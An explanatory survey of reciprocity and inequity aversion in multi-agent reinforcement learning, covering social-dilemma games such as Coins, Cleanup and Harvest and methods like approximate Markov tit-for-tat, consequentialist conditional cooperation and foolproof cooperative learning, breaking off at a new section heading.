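# Reciprocity and inequity aversion in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how artificial agents learn to cooperate in social dilemmas

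## What is a sequential social dilemma, and why do ordinary learning agents defect in one?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents share an environment and each learns, by trial and error, to earn more reward. When their interests partly conflict, they can fall into a social dilemma, in which each has a reason to act selfishly but all end up worse off if all do. People face such dilemmas when they share a fishery or maintain an irrigation canal together. Agents that learn only from their own reward usually handle these dilemmas badly, and since about 2017 researchers have tried to improve them with two ideas from the study of human cooperation. One is reciprocity, which means returning good for good and harm for harm. The other is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal rewards that can apply to having more than others as well as less.

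Social scientists developed both ideas on very simple games, and the best known of these is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the payoffs below in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

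| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs R (reward for mutual cooperation, here 3), P (punishment for mutual defection, 1), T (temptation, 5) and S (the "sucker's" payoff, 0). Defecting earns you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. The same holds for the other player, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

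Repetition changes this, because a player can respond to what the other did earlier. In the 1980s Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. It also won a second tournament, whose entrants all knew the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first; provocable, meaning that it answers a defection at once; forgiving, meaning that it goes back to cooperating as soon as the other player does; and clear, meaning that the other player can recognise its pattern and adapt.

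Suppose a player facing tit-for-tat values each round at a fraction γ of the round before. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ). Always defecting earns 5 once and then 1 a round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − γ²). Cooperating beats always defecting when γ is above 1/2, and beats alternating when γ is above 2/3. A selfish but patient player therefore does best by cooperating, which is what Axelrod meant by saying that the future must cast a large enough shadow.

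Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium, though. Cooperating with a partner who always defects only loses points, so neither agent gains by changing strategy alone. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, point out that the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, including both "always defect" and tit-for-tat. Most of the trouble with learning agents comes from which equilibrium they reach.

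Tit-for-tat is also less dominant than its reputation suggests. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code of all 63 entries to run again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays, and a more elaborate relative of it, by Otto Borufsen, won about 31%. But the field suited tit-for-tat, because many of the other programs resembled it or cooperated well with it, and the average cooperation rate was 75%. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, Borufsen's entry overtook it. Tit-for-tat handles such errors badly because, after one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players go on punishing each other in turn. When the team added 209 newer strategies, without random flips, strategies that a computer had optimised by training took most of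 the top places, and the best of the original entries came 16th. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* describes a similar result from a study of 195 strategies, in which the winners were nice and reciprocal, but also clever, adaptable and slightly envious.

### From single choices to whole patterns of behaviour

A reinforcement learning agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward and adjusts. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. A value function estimates the future reward the agent can expect from a given state, with later rewards counting for less by the factor γ per step. A Q-function estimates the same thing for taking one particular action in that state first. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, the agent corrects its estimate after every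 step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward, s′ the next state and α a small step size. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available to the agent next. The term in brackets is the difference between the outcome and the prediction. Designers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself.

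The standard model of several agents acting in the same world is a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and all the players' actions, and a reward function for each player. Usually each player sees only part of the state. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest case, with one state and two actions for each player.

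In larger Markov games no action carries the label "cooperate". An agent steps left, turns round, picks up an apple. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, therefore apply the words to whole policies. They take one set of policies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting, let members of the two sets play each other, and average the long-run payoffs. The results fill in a table like the one above. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, starting from some state, the table satisfies these conditions:

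- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R ("greed"), or P > S ("fear"), or both.

Researchers still have to decide which policies count as cooperative and which as defecting. In Gathering, a game by Leibo and colleagues, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival from the game for a while. The researchers used the rate of firing to measure defection. They concede that cooperativeness is a matter of degree and that their two sets of policies need not cover every possible policy. So whether a game counts as a dilemma depends partly on how researchers classify the policies.

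With more than two players, a payoff table becomes unwieldy. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The diagram has two curves, which show what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting as ℓ, the number of other players who cooperate, increases. In a social dilemma, each player must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than a lone cooperator would earn. The defection curve must also lie above the cooperation curve at the left end, where few others cooperate (fear), at the right end, where many do (greed), or at both.

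With two players the diagram has only those two ends, and the three classic games, with payoffs from Leibo and colleagues, look like this:

| Game | Left end, other defects: cooperate / defect | Right end, other cooperates: cooperate / defect | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 / 1 | 3 / 4 | fear and greed |
| Chicken | 1 / 0 | 3 / 4 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 0 / 1 | 4 / 3 | fear |

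Hughes and colleagues call a sequential social dilemma *intertemporal* if defecting is the best policy over a short enough horizon, so that the harm to the group shows up only later.

### Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the later research uses three small grid worlds.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, introduced Coins, a game in which a red and a blue player move around a five-by-five board where red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2, so the pair's total falls by 1. Each player can expect to finish with about 0 if both pick up every coin they can, whereas every coin adds 1 to the pair's total if each takes only its own colour.

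The other two come from Hughes and colleagues and have five players, each of whom sees only the area around itself. In both, an apple is worth 1 point. Cleanup is a public-goods problem, in which someone must give up reward to provide a benefit everyone shares. Apples grow in a field fed by an aquifer elsewhere on the map. As waste builds up in the aquifer, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Each episode begins with slightly too much waste for apples to grow, so nobody can eat until someone leaves the field to clean. Cleaning earns no points, so a player earns more by staying among the apples while others clean.

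Harvest is a commons problem, in which players are tempted to use up a shared stock of apples. The chance that a collected apple grows back depends on how many uncollected apples remain within two squares. It is 5% per step with three or more, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none, so a patch stripped of all its apples stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. A cooperator has to leave apples uneaten even though another player may take them a moment later.

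Players in both games also carry a fining beam. A hit takes 1 point from the user and 50 points, the value of fifty apples, from the target. Nobody receives the lost points, and no one loses points for a miss.

To check that these games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues changed the rules to force agents to cooperate or defect. In Harvest, they barred some agents from picking in thin patches. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. They then trained the agents and plotted Schelling diagrams of their earnings. The curves have the shape expected of a social dilemma, but they are based on particular trained agents, and more skilled cooperators or defectors would shift them.

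### Why independent learners defect

Ordinarily, each agent in such a game is trained to maximise its own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a kind of bounded rationality, because the agents do not reason about one another's learning. Foerster and colleagues call such agents naive learners. At each update, a naive learner changes its policy in the way that would earn it more reward if the other player kept behaving as it does now. The update does not account for how defecting now may teach the other player to defect later.

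In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents start out acting more or less at random, whatever happened in the last round. Against a partner like that, defecting earns more now and loses nothing later, so both drift towards defection. Once both defect, an agent that tries cooperating gets the sucker's payoff. Reciprocating would earn more if the other player already reciprocated, but neither does. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain this in terms of basins of attraction, arguing that when agents have many possible policies, more starting points lead to mutual defection than to policies that sustain cooperation.

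They also tested learners in conditions that should have made cooperation easy. The learners could remember the previous round, which is enough to play tit-for-tat, and every game started as if both players had just cooperated. Cooperation emerged reliably only when the temptation payoff was so low that cooperating was the better move whatever the other player did, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma. Foerster and colleagues found much the same. Over 50 training runs, their naive learners averaged −1.98 a step in a game that gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. In Coins, naive learners picked up coins of either colour.

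An agent in Coins needs memory to reciprocate, because the current board does not show who took whose coin. Memory makes conditional cooperation possible, but mutual defection remains just as stable as it is without it.

Delayed consequences make the problem worse in Cleanup and Harvest. An agent is rewarded for picking an apple immediately, but the damage comes many steps later, is spread over five players and is mixed with the effects of everyone else's choices, so the agent has little chance of connecting the two. Hughes and colleagues trained baseline agents with A3C, a standard method that learns a policy and a value function together, and these agents failed to find good outcomes in either game.

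In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues found that more patient agents, those that discounted the future less, fired at each other more. Removing a rival brings no immediate reward. The benefit, a stretch of time alone with the apples, comes later, so only a patient agent learns that firing is worthwhile. Scarcity also made agents more aggressive, since they had little reason to fight when apples were plentiful.

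Whether agents defect also depends on how hard each behaviour is to learn. Larger neural networks produced more defection in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival takes skill. They produced less in a companion game, Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more by catching prey together and the difficult part is coordinating. Both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas when represented as payoff tables, which leave out these differences in difficulty.

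The rule that independent learners defect has at least one proven exception. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) studied two Q-learners that remember one round and share a single table of value estimates. Both begin by always defecting, but the table's initial estimate for cooperating after mutual defection is higher than the true value of defecting forever. As the agents defect, their estimate for defection falls towards its true value. When it drops below the estimate for cooperation, which has not changed, both switch and begin to alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation then falls too, and they settle into a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise.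 The proof requires small learning steps and little random exploration. In simulations with a 20% exploration rate, cooperation did not appear.

Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on self-play, although they cite simulations in which separate learners still cooperate most of the time. In self-play, the shared table makes both agents switch at the same moment, whereas an agent switching alone would have earned the sucker's payoff. The result also depends on the payoffs, because Pavlov is stable only if γ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P). That fraction is 1 for both Axelrod's payoffs (2/2) and those of Foerster and colleagues (1/1). Since γ is below 1, the theorem does not apply to those games and does not contradict the defection that naive learners showed there. Where it does apply, the cooperation may be unwelcome, as when two learners set prices for rival sellers and the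 outcome is what economists call collusion.

### Why the group's total reward is not a full answer

Training every agent on the sum of everyone's rewards removes the temptation to defect, but it leaves the agents open to exploitation by selfish ones. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried this in the game Coins. When both players were trained this way, each learned to take only coins of its own colour, and they averaged 68 points apiece, compared with 2 for pairs trained on their own rewards. When one of these cooperators played a selfishly trained agent, the cooperator scored −56 and the selfish agent 109. Agents trained on the summed reward never meet a defector during training, so they don't learn how to respond to one.

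Larger groups bring a second difficulty. If five agents all receive the group's total reward, most of each agent's reward comes from the other four. An agent that does nothing useful is still rewarded, and one that does something useful can hardly tell. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier work by Sunehag and others on this "lazy agent" problem and say that it gets worse as the number of agents grows. They also object that agents trained on a group reward fit too closely to their particular co-players, and that in realistic settings nobody may have access to everyone's rewards, for example for privacy reasons. The last objection also applies to their own remedy, since their inequity-averse agents observe a running average of every player's reward.

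Their remaining argument is that if the aim of the research is to find out how cooperation can arise among individuals with separate interests, giving them all a single interest assumes the answer.

### How researchers score the outcome

Reward measures how well an agent is doing in a single-player game, but no single number measures how well a group with mixed motives is doing. Later work repeatedly uses three measures from Hughes and colleagues.

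Collective return is the total reward that all players earn in an episode, which their formula also divides by the episode's length. Fines reduce it, so a group that protects its apples by fining heavily can eat many apples and still have a low collective return. They therefore report the number of apples eaten separately.

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the usual index of income inequality. With N players earning R₁ to R_N,

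E = 1 − ( Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| ) / ( 2N Σᵢ Rᵢ )

It equals 1 when all players earn the same and 0.2 when one player out of five takes everything. The formula is reliable only while returns are positive, and a few fines of 50 points can push a player's return below zero.

Sustainability is the average time step at which players collect their rewards. In a Harvest episode of 1,000 steps, a group that picks steadily scores around 500, and one that strips the map in the first hundred steps scores below 100. For Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues also count how many squares of waste the players clear. That count can be high while equality is low, such as when two players do all the cleaning and the other three eat the apples.

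## How can an agent play tit-for-tat when no action is labelled "cooperate"?

Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. In Coins, that move might have been a step to the left, and copying it would achieve nothing. To reciprocate in such a game, an agent needs a way to tell whether its partner has been cooperating and a way to respond if it hasn't.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a cooperative policy and a selfish policy in advance, then switches between them using a hand-written rule. The agent can train for as long as it needs, but it then plays a single game with an unknown partner. Earlier algorithms for Markov games deterred defection by threatening to defect the next time the whole game was played. An amTFT agent plays only once, so it has to punish and forgive before the game ends.

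### How approximate Markov tit-for-tat works

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train two pairs of policies by self-play. In one run each agent receives only its own reward, which produces selfish policies. In the other each receives the sum of both rewards, which produces cooperative ones. Keep both halves of each pair, so that the agent also knows what a cooperative partner would do in any position.
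2. Start the game by playing the cooperative policy.
3. After each of the partner's moves, estimate how much the partner gained by departing from the cooperative policy. This gain is the "debit".
4. Add up the debits, and keep cooperating while the total is below a fixed threshold.
5. When the total passes the threshold, play the selfish policy for k steps, with k large enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
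6. Reset the total to zero and return to cooperating, whatever the partner did during the punishment.

The agent estimates the debit by simulation. If the partner made the move that the cooperative policy recommends, the debit is zero. Otherwise the agent plays many copies of the game forward from the current position, a technique known as a rollout. In half of the copies the partner makes the move it really made, and in the other half it makes the recommended move. Both players cooperate from then on in every copy. The debit is the difference between the partner's average reward in the two halves:

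d = Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, a*)

Here a is the partner's actual move, a* is the recommended one, and Q₂ is the partner's expected reward if both players cooperate afterwards.

To choose k, the agent compares two futures for the partner, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both play selfishly for k steps and then cooperate. The punishment is long enough when

V₂(cooperate) − V₂(selfish for k steps, then cooperate) > m × d

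where V₂ is the partner's expected reward and m is a multiplier greater than 1. Lerer and Peysakhovich print the two terms on the left in the opposite order, which looks like a slip. Punishment lowers the partner's reward, so the printed difference would be negative and could never exceed a positive debit. Their description in words matches the version given here.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blue player takes a red coin and incurs a debit of 1, that m is 2, and that the blue player loses 0.1 points for each step of punishment. The punishment must last until the blue player has lost more than m times the debit, which is 2 points. It loses exactly 2 points in twenty steps, so k is 21, and taking the coin leaves it 1.1 points worse off overall. If m were 1, k would be 11 and the overall loss would be only 0.1 points, so a small error in the simulations could leave the blue player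 better off for taking the coin.

The designer has to balance deterrence against false alarms when choosing the threshold and the multiplier m. A high threshold stops the agent from punishing a partner because of noise in its estimates, but it lets the partner keep small gains from cheating. A high multiplier deters cheating more strongly, but it makes each false alarm more harmful to both players.

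The debit counts only what the partner gained, so it leaves out the 2 points the red player loses when the other player takes a red coin. A partner who harmed the agent without gaining anything would therefore add nothing to the debit and go unpunished. The rule removes the gain from cheating, which is enough to deter a selfish partner but not a spiteful one.

### When cooperation is the partner's best reply

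Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that amTFT gives a partner reason to cooperate under certain conditions. Let d* be the most a partner could gain from a single departure from cooperation. Suppose that in every state the partner expects mutual cooperation to be worth more than mutual selfish play by more than d*/γ. Then even a partner who knows everything about the game and the agent does best by cooperating while the agent cooperates and playing selfishly while the agent punishes. Without noise, two players who start out cooperating never stop. The condition divides d* by γ because the punishment begins one step after the gain.

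The proof treats the amTFT agent as part of the partner's environment and adds the number of remaining punishment steps to the state. It then checks that the partner cannot gain from a single deviation in any state.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent knows the policies and their values exactly.
- The selfish policies form an equilibrium that is worse for the partner than cooperation.
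- Selfish play remains the partner's best reply during a punishment, even though the punishment will end after k steps. Lerer and Peysakhovich say that this is sufficient but not necessary, and that a designer could instead train an agent to find the best reply to a punishment.
- Cooperative policies are exchangeable, meaning that a player can follow its half of one cooperative pair while its partner follows the other half of a different pair, and they still cooperate perfectly and divide the total in the same way.

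With Axelrod's payoffs, a single defection gains 2 points, and each round of mutual defection yields 2 points less than mutual cooperation. If k can be chosen freely, the theorem's condition becomes 2/(1 − γ) > 2/γ, or γ > 1/2, while ordinary tit-for-tat needs γ > 2/3. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the gap to tit-for-tat punishing for only one round. A longer punishment works with less patient partners. At γ = 0.6, which is too low for tit-for-tat, a defector would lose 1.92 points over two rounds of mutual defection, less than the 2 it gained, but 2.35 over three.

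### How amTFT performed

Lerer and Peysakhovich held tournaments in Coins and in a version of the Atari game Pong, with 1,000 games for each pairing of strategies. They scored each strategy in three ways:

- Self-match is what the strategy earns against itself.
- Safety is what it earns against a selfish agent, minus what a selfish agent earns against another selfish agent. A large negative number means that the strategy is easy to exploit.
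- Incentive is what a partner earns by cooperating with the strategy, minus what the partner earns by being selfish towards it. A positive number means that cooperating pays.

The results for Coins were:

| Strategy | Self-match | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

A selfish agent earned 32 points against amTFT, while a cooperator would have earned 65. amTFT lost little by being cautious, since it earned nearly as much against itself as pure cooperators did. A selfish partner could still exploit it somewhat by cheating again each time it went back to cooperating after a punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising the multiplier after each punishment to limit this.

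The grim agent in the last row judges actions instead of values. If its partner makes any move other than the one the cooperative policy recommends, it plays selfishly for the rest of the game. It did about as badly as a purely selfish agent, even against itself. In Coins, a player can often reach a coin equally quickly by going up and then left or left and then up, so two good cooperators may choose different routes, and the grim agent treats the difference as defection. Against unconditional cooperators it earned as much as a selfish agent, so it was exploiting partners that had done it no harm. amTFT avoids this mistake because two moves with the same consequences produce a debit of about zero.

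In the Pong version, a player earns 1 point for scoring and loses 2 when the other player scores, so their combined score is highest if nobody scores. The agents learned directly from the pixels on the screen. Cooperators learned to hit the ball gently back and forth. Against itself, amTFT averaged −2, compared with −1 for cooperators and −7 for selfish agents.

amTFT's other Pong results are less clear. Lerer and Peysakhovich report a safety score of −1 and an incentive score of 2.5, but the scores calculated from their full table of match results are −4 and 0. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, ran another tournament with the same 18 pairs of trained Pong agents and got −5.2 for safety and 2.6 for incentive. By all three safety scores, amTFT is far harder to exploit than an unconditional cooperator,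 which scored about −18. The evidence that amTFT gives its partner a reason to cooperate is much weaker in Pong than in Coins.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested amTFT as a teacher. They fixed one player's strategy in Coins and let a new, selfish agent learn from scratch against it. Learners paired with an unconditional cooperator or a selfish agent learned to take every coin, though more slowly with the selfish agent, which left them few coins to learn from. Learners paired with amTFT learned to cooperate, and both players earned more. Unlike the agents of Foerster and colleagues, amTFT does not predict how the learner will change. It makes cheating unprofitable, and the learner discovers this by trial and error. The researchers tried to repeat the experiment in Pong, but their training method was unstable at the discount rate the experiment required.

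Running the simulations takes a lot of computing time, because the agent has to play out many copies of the game after each suspicious move. A trained Q-function could replace them, but small biases in its estimates add up over a long game. It must also accurately estimate the value of moves that cooperators never make. Cooperative agents in Coins, for example, never take each other's coins, so their experience doesn't show what doing so is worth. Lerer and Peysakhovich got a Q-function to work in Coins by adding a second round of training in which one player mixed cooperative, selfish and random moves, but it still maintained cooperation less efficiently than the simulations did.

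### Judging a partner by one's own reward

amTFT needs to see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer designed a simpler strategy for games in which it can't. In their game Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and neither can see the other's side. Fish appear on one side as young fish worth 1 point and swim to the other side, where they are mature and worth 3. The pair earns most if each agent leaves the young fish alone, but each is tempted to catch them.

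An agent in Fishery can still observe how well it is doing. If its partner lets the young fish through, it will catch many mature ones. Consequentialist conditional cooperation, or CCC, uses only this information. The agent keeps track of its average reward and plays the cooperative policy while the average is above a threshold and the selfish policy while it is below. The threshold is

(1 − λ) × (average reward when both cooperate) + λ × (average reward when the agent cooperates and the partner defects)

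where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. For example, if mutual cooperation earns 1 point a step, being exploited earns 0.2, and λ is 0.05, the threshold is 0.96.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run results. If the partner always cooperates, both players end up with the average reward of mutual cooperation. If the partner keeps the agent's average below the threshold, the partner itself earns no more than it would from mutual defection. A partner can also win back the agent's cooperation faster by giving it extra reward, which they compare to "giving flowers to apologize". The second result doesn't cover a partner who cheats a little but stops before the agent's average falls below the threshold. In the example, a partner could hold the agent's average at 0.97 forever without triggering a response. They also acknowledge that CCC offers no general guarantee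 against a partner that sets out to destroy value.

The proof assumes that the game is ergodic in its rewards, meaning that any pair of policies settles down to a fixed long-run average reward wherever the game starts. It also assumes that selfish play remains advantageous against a cooperator even when a player mixes it with cooperation, and it requires the same exchangeability as amTFT. Over a short game, luck can leave a cooperating pair below their long-run average. In practice, the agent simulates batches of games with a cooperative partner and with a selfish one, and uses them to set a threshold for each time step. In Fishery, Peysakhovich and Lerer based the cooperative part of the threshold on the 10th percentile of the simulated scores, so that a cooperative partner would rarely fall below it.

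In Fishery, CCC agents cooperated with cooperators and with each other, and quickly stopped selfish partners from exploiting them. In ordinary Pong, CCC did as well as amTFT or slightly better, with much less computation. Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the rules so that a player who conceded a point lost nothing 90% of the time and 20 points the other 10%. This kept the average loss at 2 points but made losses rare and large.

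| Strategy | Pong: self-match | Pong: safety | Pong: incentive | Risky Pong: self-match | Risky Pong: safety | Risky Pong: incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always selfish | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |

Over games of 1,000 steps in risky Pong, a selfish partner could score many times before the CCC agent suffered a loss and detected the selfishness, so a partner now earned more by being selfish. amTFT still protected itself against selfish partners because it evaluates the expected consequences of a move when the partner makes it, although it cooperated less well with itself than before.

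Peysakhovich and Lerer describe this as the difference between judging outcomes and judging intentions. They illustrate it with an experiment by the psychologist Fiery Cushman and colleagues, in which one person divides money by choosing which of two dice to roll. One die usually gives an even split and the other usually gives an unfair one. A CCC agent would hold a bad roll against a person who chose the fair die, while an agent that judges intentions would look only at the choice of die. People in the experiment gave a lot of weight to the result of the roll, so CCC may be closer to human behavior than amTFT is. "Intention" here means only the expected effect of a move, and neither method tries to infer the partner's goal.

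### Learning to cooperate and retaliate during play

Both methods need a training period before the agent meets other players. In *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019) wanted agents that could learn a game together from scratch without any of them being exploited along the way. They looked for a learning equilibrium, a set of learning algorithms such that, after some point, no player can raise its average payoff by switching algorithms.

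Each agent in their method learns a set of Q-functions while it plays. One describes the joint plan that earns the group the most. For every player j, the agent also learns how much j could earn by defecting while the others cooperate, and how much j could still earn if all the others tried to keep its score down. The game repeats many times, and if player j departs from the plan, the others retaliate for K whole games, where

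K = (defection payoff − cooperation payoff) / (cooperation payoff − payoff under retaliation)

rounded up to a whole number. Jacq and colleagues tested this on a game in which three players share a cake. If everyone shares, each gets 1/3. A player who robs the others gets 1/2, and if the other two respond by poisoning the cake, the robber can get no more than 0. K is then (1/2 − 1/3)/(1/3 − 0) = 1/2, which rounds up to 1. One theft followed by one retaliation averages 1/4 a game, which is less than the 1/3 from sharing. In practice, Jacq and colleagues found that one extra retaliation made the method noticeably more robust to selfish learners.

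They proved that the method is a learning equilibrium for repeated symmetric games, in which all players face the same opportunities. They also tested it against two kinds of selfish learner in four matrix games and four small grid worlds. In all eight, a selfish learner earned no more against a foolproof agent than another foolproof agent did. In the cake game, a selfish Q-learner that faced two foolproof agents learned to share.

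The method also handles games where the best joint plan treats the players unequally. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 10 and the cooperator loses 3, while mutual cooperation gives each player −1. The group earns the most when one player exploits the other. Foolproof agents take turns exploiting each other, so each averages 3.5. Jacq and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game, rotating the roles this way gives the worst-off player the highest possible average.

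This method requires a lot of coordination. All players must see one another's actions and rewards. Learners sometimes explore by making random moves, which look like defections, so the agents must agree in advance on when to explore. The theory covers only one defector at a time. The experiments used small games and stored the learned values in tables, and such tables would not scale to a game like Pong.

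In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) did not assume that agents can directly check what their partners are doing. Their agents follow an agreed schedule for learning to maximise the players' joint welfare. Each agent infers from its partner's behaviour whether the partner is following the schedule, and punishes it if not. In two sequential social dilemmas, these agents cooperated with each other and largely avoided exploitation by selfish learners.

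### When the helper cannot be repaid directly

Tit-for-tat requires that the player you helped can help you back. Suppose that A can help B, B can help C, C can help D, and only D can help A. All four do well if everyone helps the next player, but B cannot reward A for helping or punish A for refusing.

*Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) introduces a game called Collect to study such cases. Four agents each move around their own room, where coins of different colours appear. When an agent picks up a coin, the agent whose colour it is gets 2 points, and the collector loses 1 if the coin is not its own colour. The colours that appear in each room therefore determine who can help whom. In the bilateral version, the agents form two pairs who can help each other. In the circular version, they form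 a ring of four.

Their agents train a separate policy for every combination of players they might help. During the game, each agent keeps two maps, one of who could help whom and one of who is helping whom. It looks for a cycle of cooperation that includes itself and adjusts how much it helps along that cycle, as in tit-for-tat. If B stops helping C, all the players in the cycle can respond, or the remaining players can look for a shorter cycle without B.

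In the bilateral version, ordinary tit-for-tat earned the group 64.1 points per 100 steps and the graph-based version earned 67.1. In the circular version, ordinary tit-for-tat fell to 5.8, close to the 2.1 of selfish agents, while the graph-based version scored 65.3.

However, the method works well only if the agents know the maps. In the circular game, one version of the agent scored 0.3 for safety and 14.5 for incentive when it was given the maps. When it had to work them out, its scores fell to −14.1 and −16.0, almost as bad as those of agents that always help. The group still earned 57.9, but only because no agent in that test was trying to cheat. The number of policies to train also doubles with each extra player.

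### What each method has to know

| Method | How it detects defection | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| amTFT | The partner's expected gain from each move | A simulator to run during play; a view of the partner's actions; the partner's rewards |
| CCC | The agent's own reward so far | A simulator, though the designer can work out thresholds in advance; both players' rewards during training; a long enough game |
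| Foolproof cooperation | Any departure from the joint plan | A symmetric game that repeats many times; everyone's actions and rewards; an agreed timetable for exploring |
| Graph-based tit-for-tat | An estimate of who is helping whom | A view of the whole game and all actions; a policy for each combination of partners; a reliable map of who can help whom |

All four need other players' rewards at some stage, because each trains its cooperative policies on a sum of several players' rewards. Later researchers have tried to relax this and other requirements, for example by training a network to estimate how much one agent's action helps another. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) keeps a simplified version of the amTFT switching rule but needs neither shared rewards nor advance training of both players' policies.

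### When there is more than one good way to cooperate

All of these methods also need an agreed definition of cooperation. amTFT and CCC define it as maximising the players' total reward and assume that cooperative policies are exchangeable. Coins satisfies this assumption because taking only your own colour is the obvious cooperative plan. Many situations have several good plans that divide the benefits differently, and two agents that have learned different plans may fail to cooperate even though neither is trying to cheat.

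*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B they get 4 and 1, if both choose S they get 2 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. Both choosing B gives the larger total, 5 against 4, but both choosing S is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a shared coin to choose between these outcomes gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. This option has the highest product of payoffs, another standard measure of fairness. A reasonable designer could pick any of the three, and two designers who train their agents separately may pick different ones.

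The researchers trained a version of amTFT whose cooperative policy can maximise any chosen measure of welfare, then paired agents from separate training runs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, these pairs usually still cooperated. In games with several fair divisions, pairs that used the same measure of welfare did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs that used different measures did much worse.

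When two agents disagree about which outcome to aim for, one can also mistake the other's moves for cheating. Stastny and colleagues made a version of Coins in which the players must collect one kind of coin together, and that coin benefits one player more than the other. An agent that cares about equality will expect the player who gains less to take an extra coin now and then. An agent that maximises the total reward may count this as a defection and punish it, although the other agent is following a fair rule. Judging moves by their value, which let amTFT avoid the grim agent's mistakes, does not help here because the two rules give the players different rewards.

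One remedy is to give the agent a list of acceptable measures of welfare. When the partner departs from the agent's plan, the agent checks whether the partner's behaviour fits another measure on the list. If it does, the agent again picks a measure at random from the list. It punishes the partner only if the behaviour fits none of them. In the two-choice game, pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. The designer has to supply the list, though, and each agent must know the other's reward function.

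Flexibility also makes an agent easier to exploit. An agent that accepts either maximising the total payoff or splitting it equally will end up with the equal split whenever its partner accepts nothing else. A designer who expects to meet flexible agents therefore has a reason to build a stubborn one, but two stubborn agents that insist on different norms will fail to cooperate. Designers choosing how flexible to make their agents are in effect playing Chicken. Stastny and colleagues conclude that norm-adaptive agents cannot remove this trade-off between cooperating reliably and being hard to exploit.

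## Can an agent learn what counts as a kind act, and return it?

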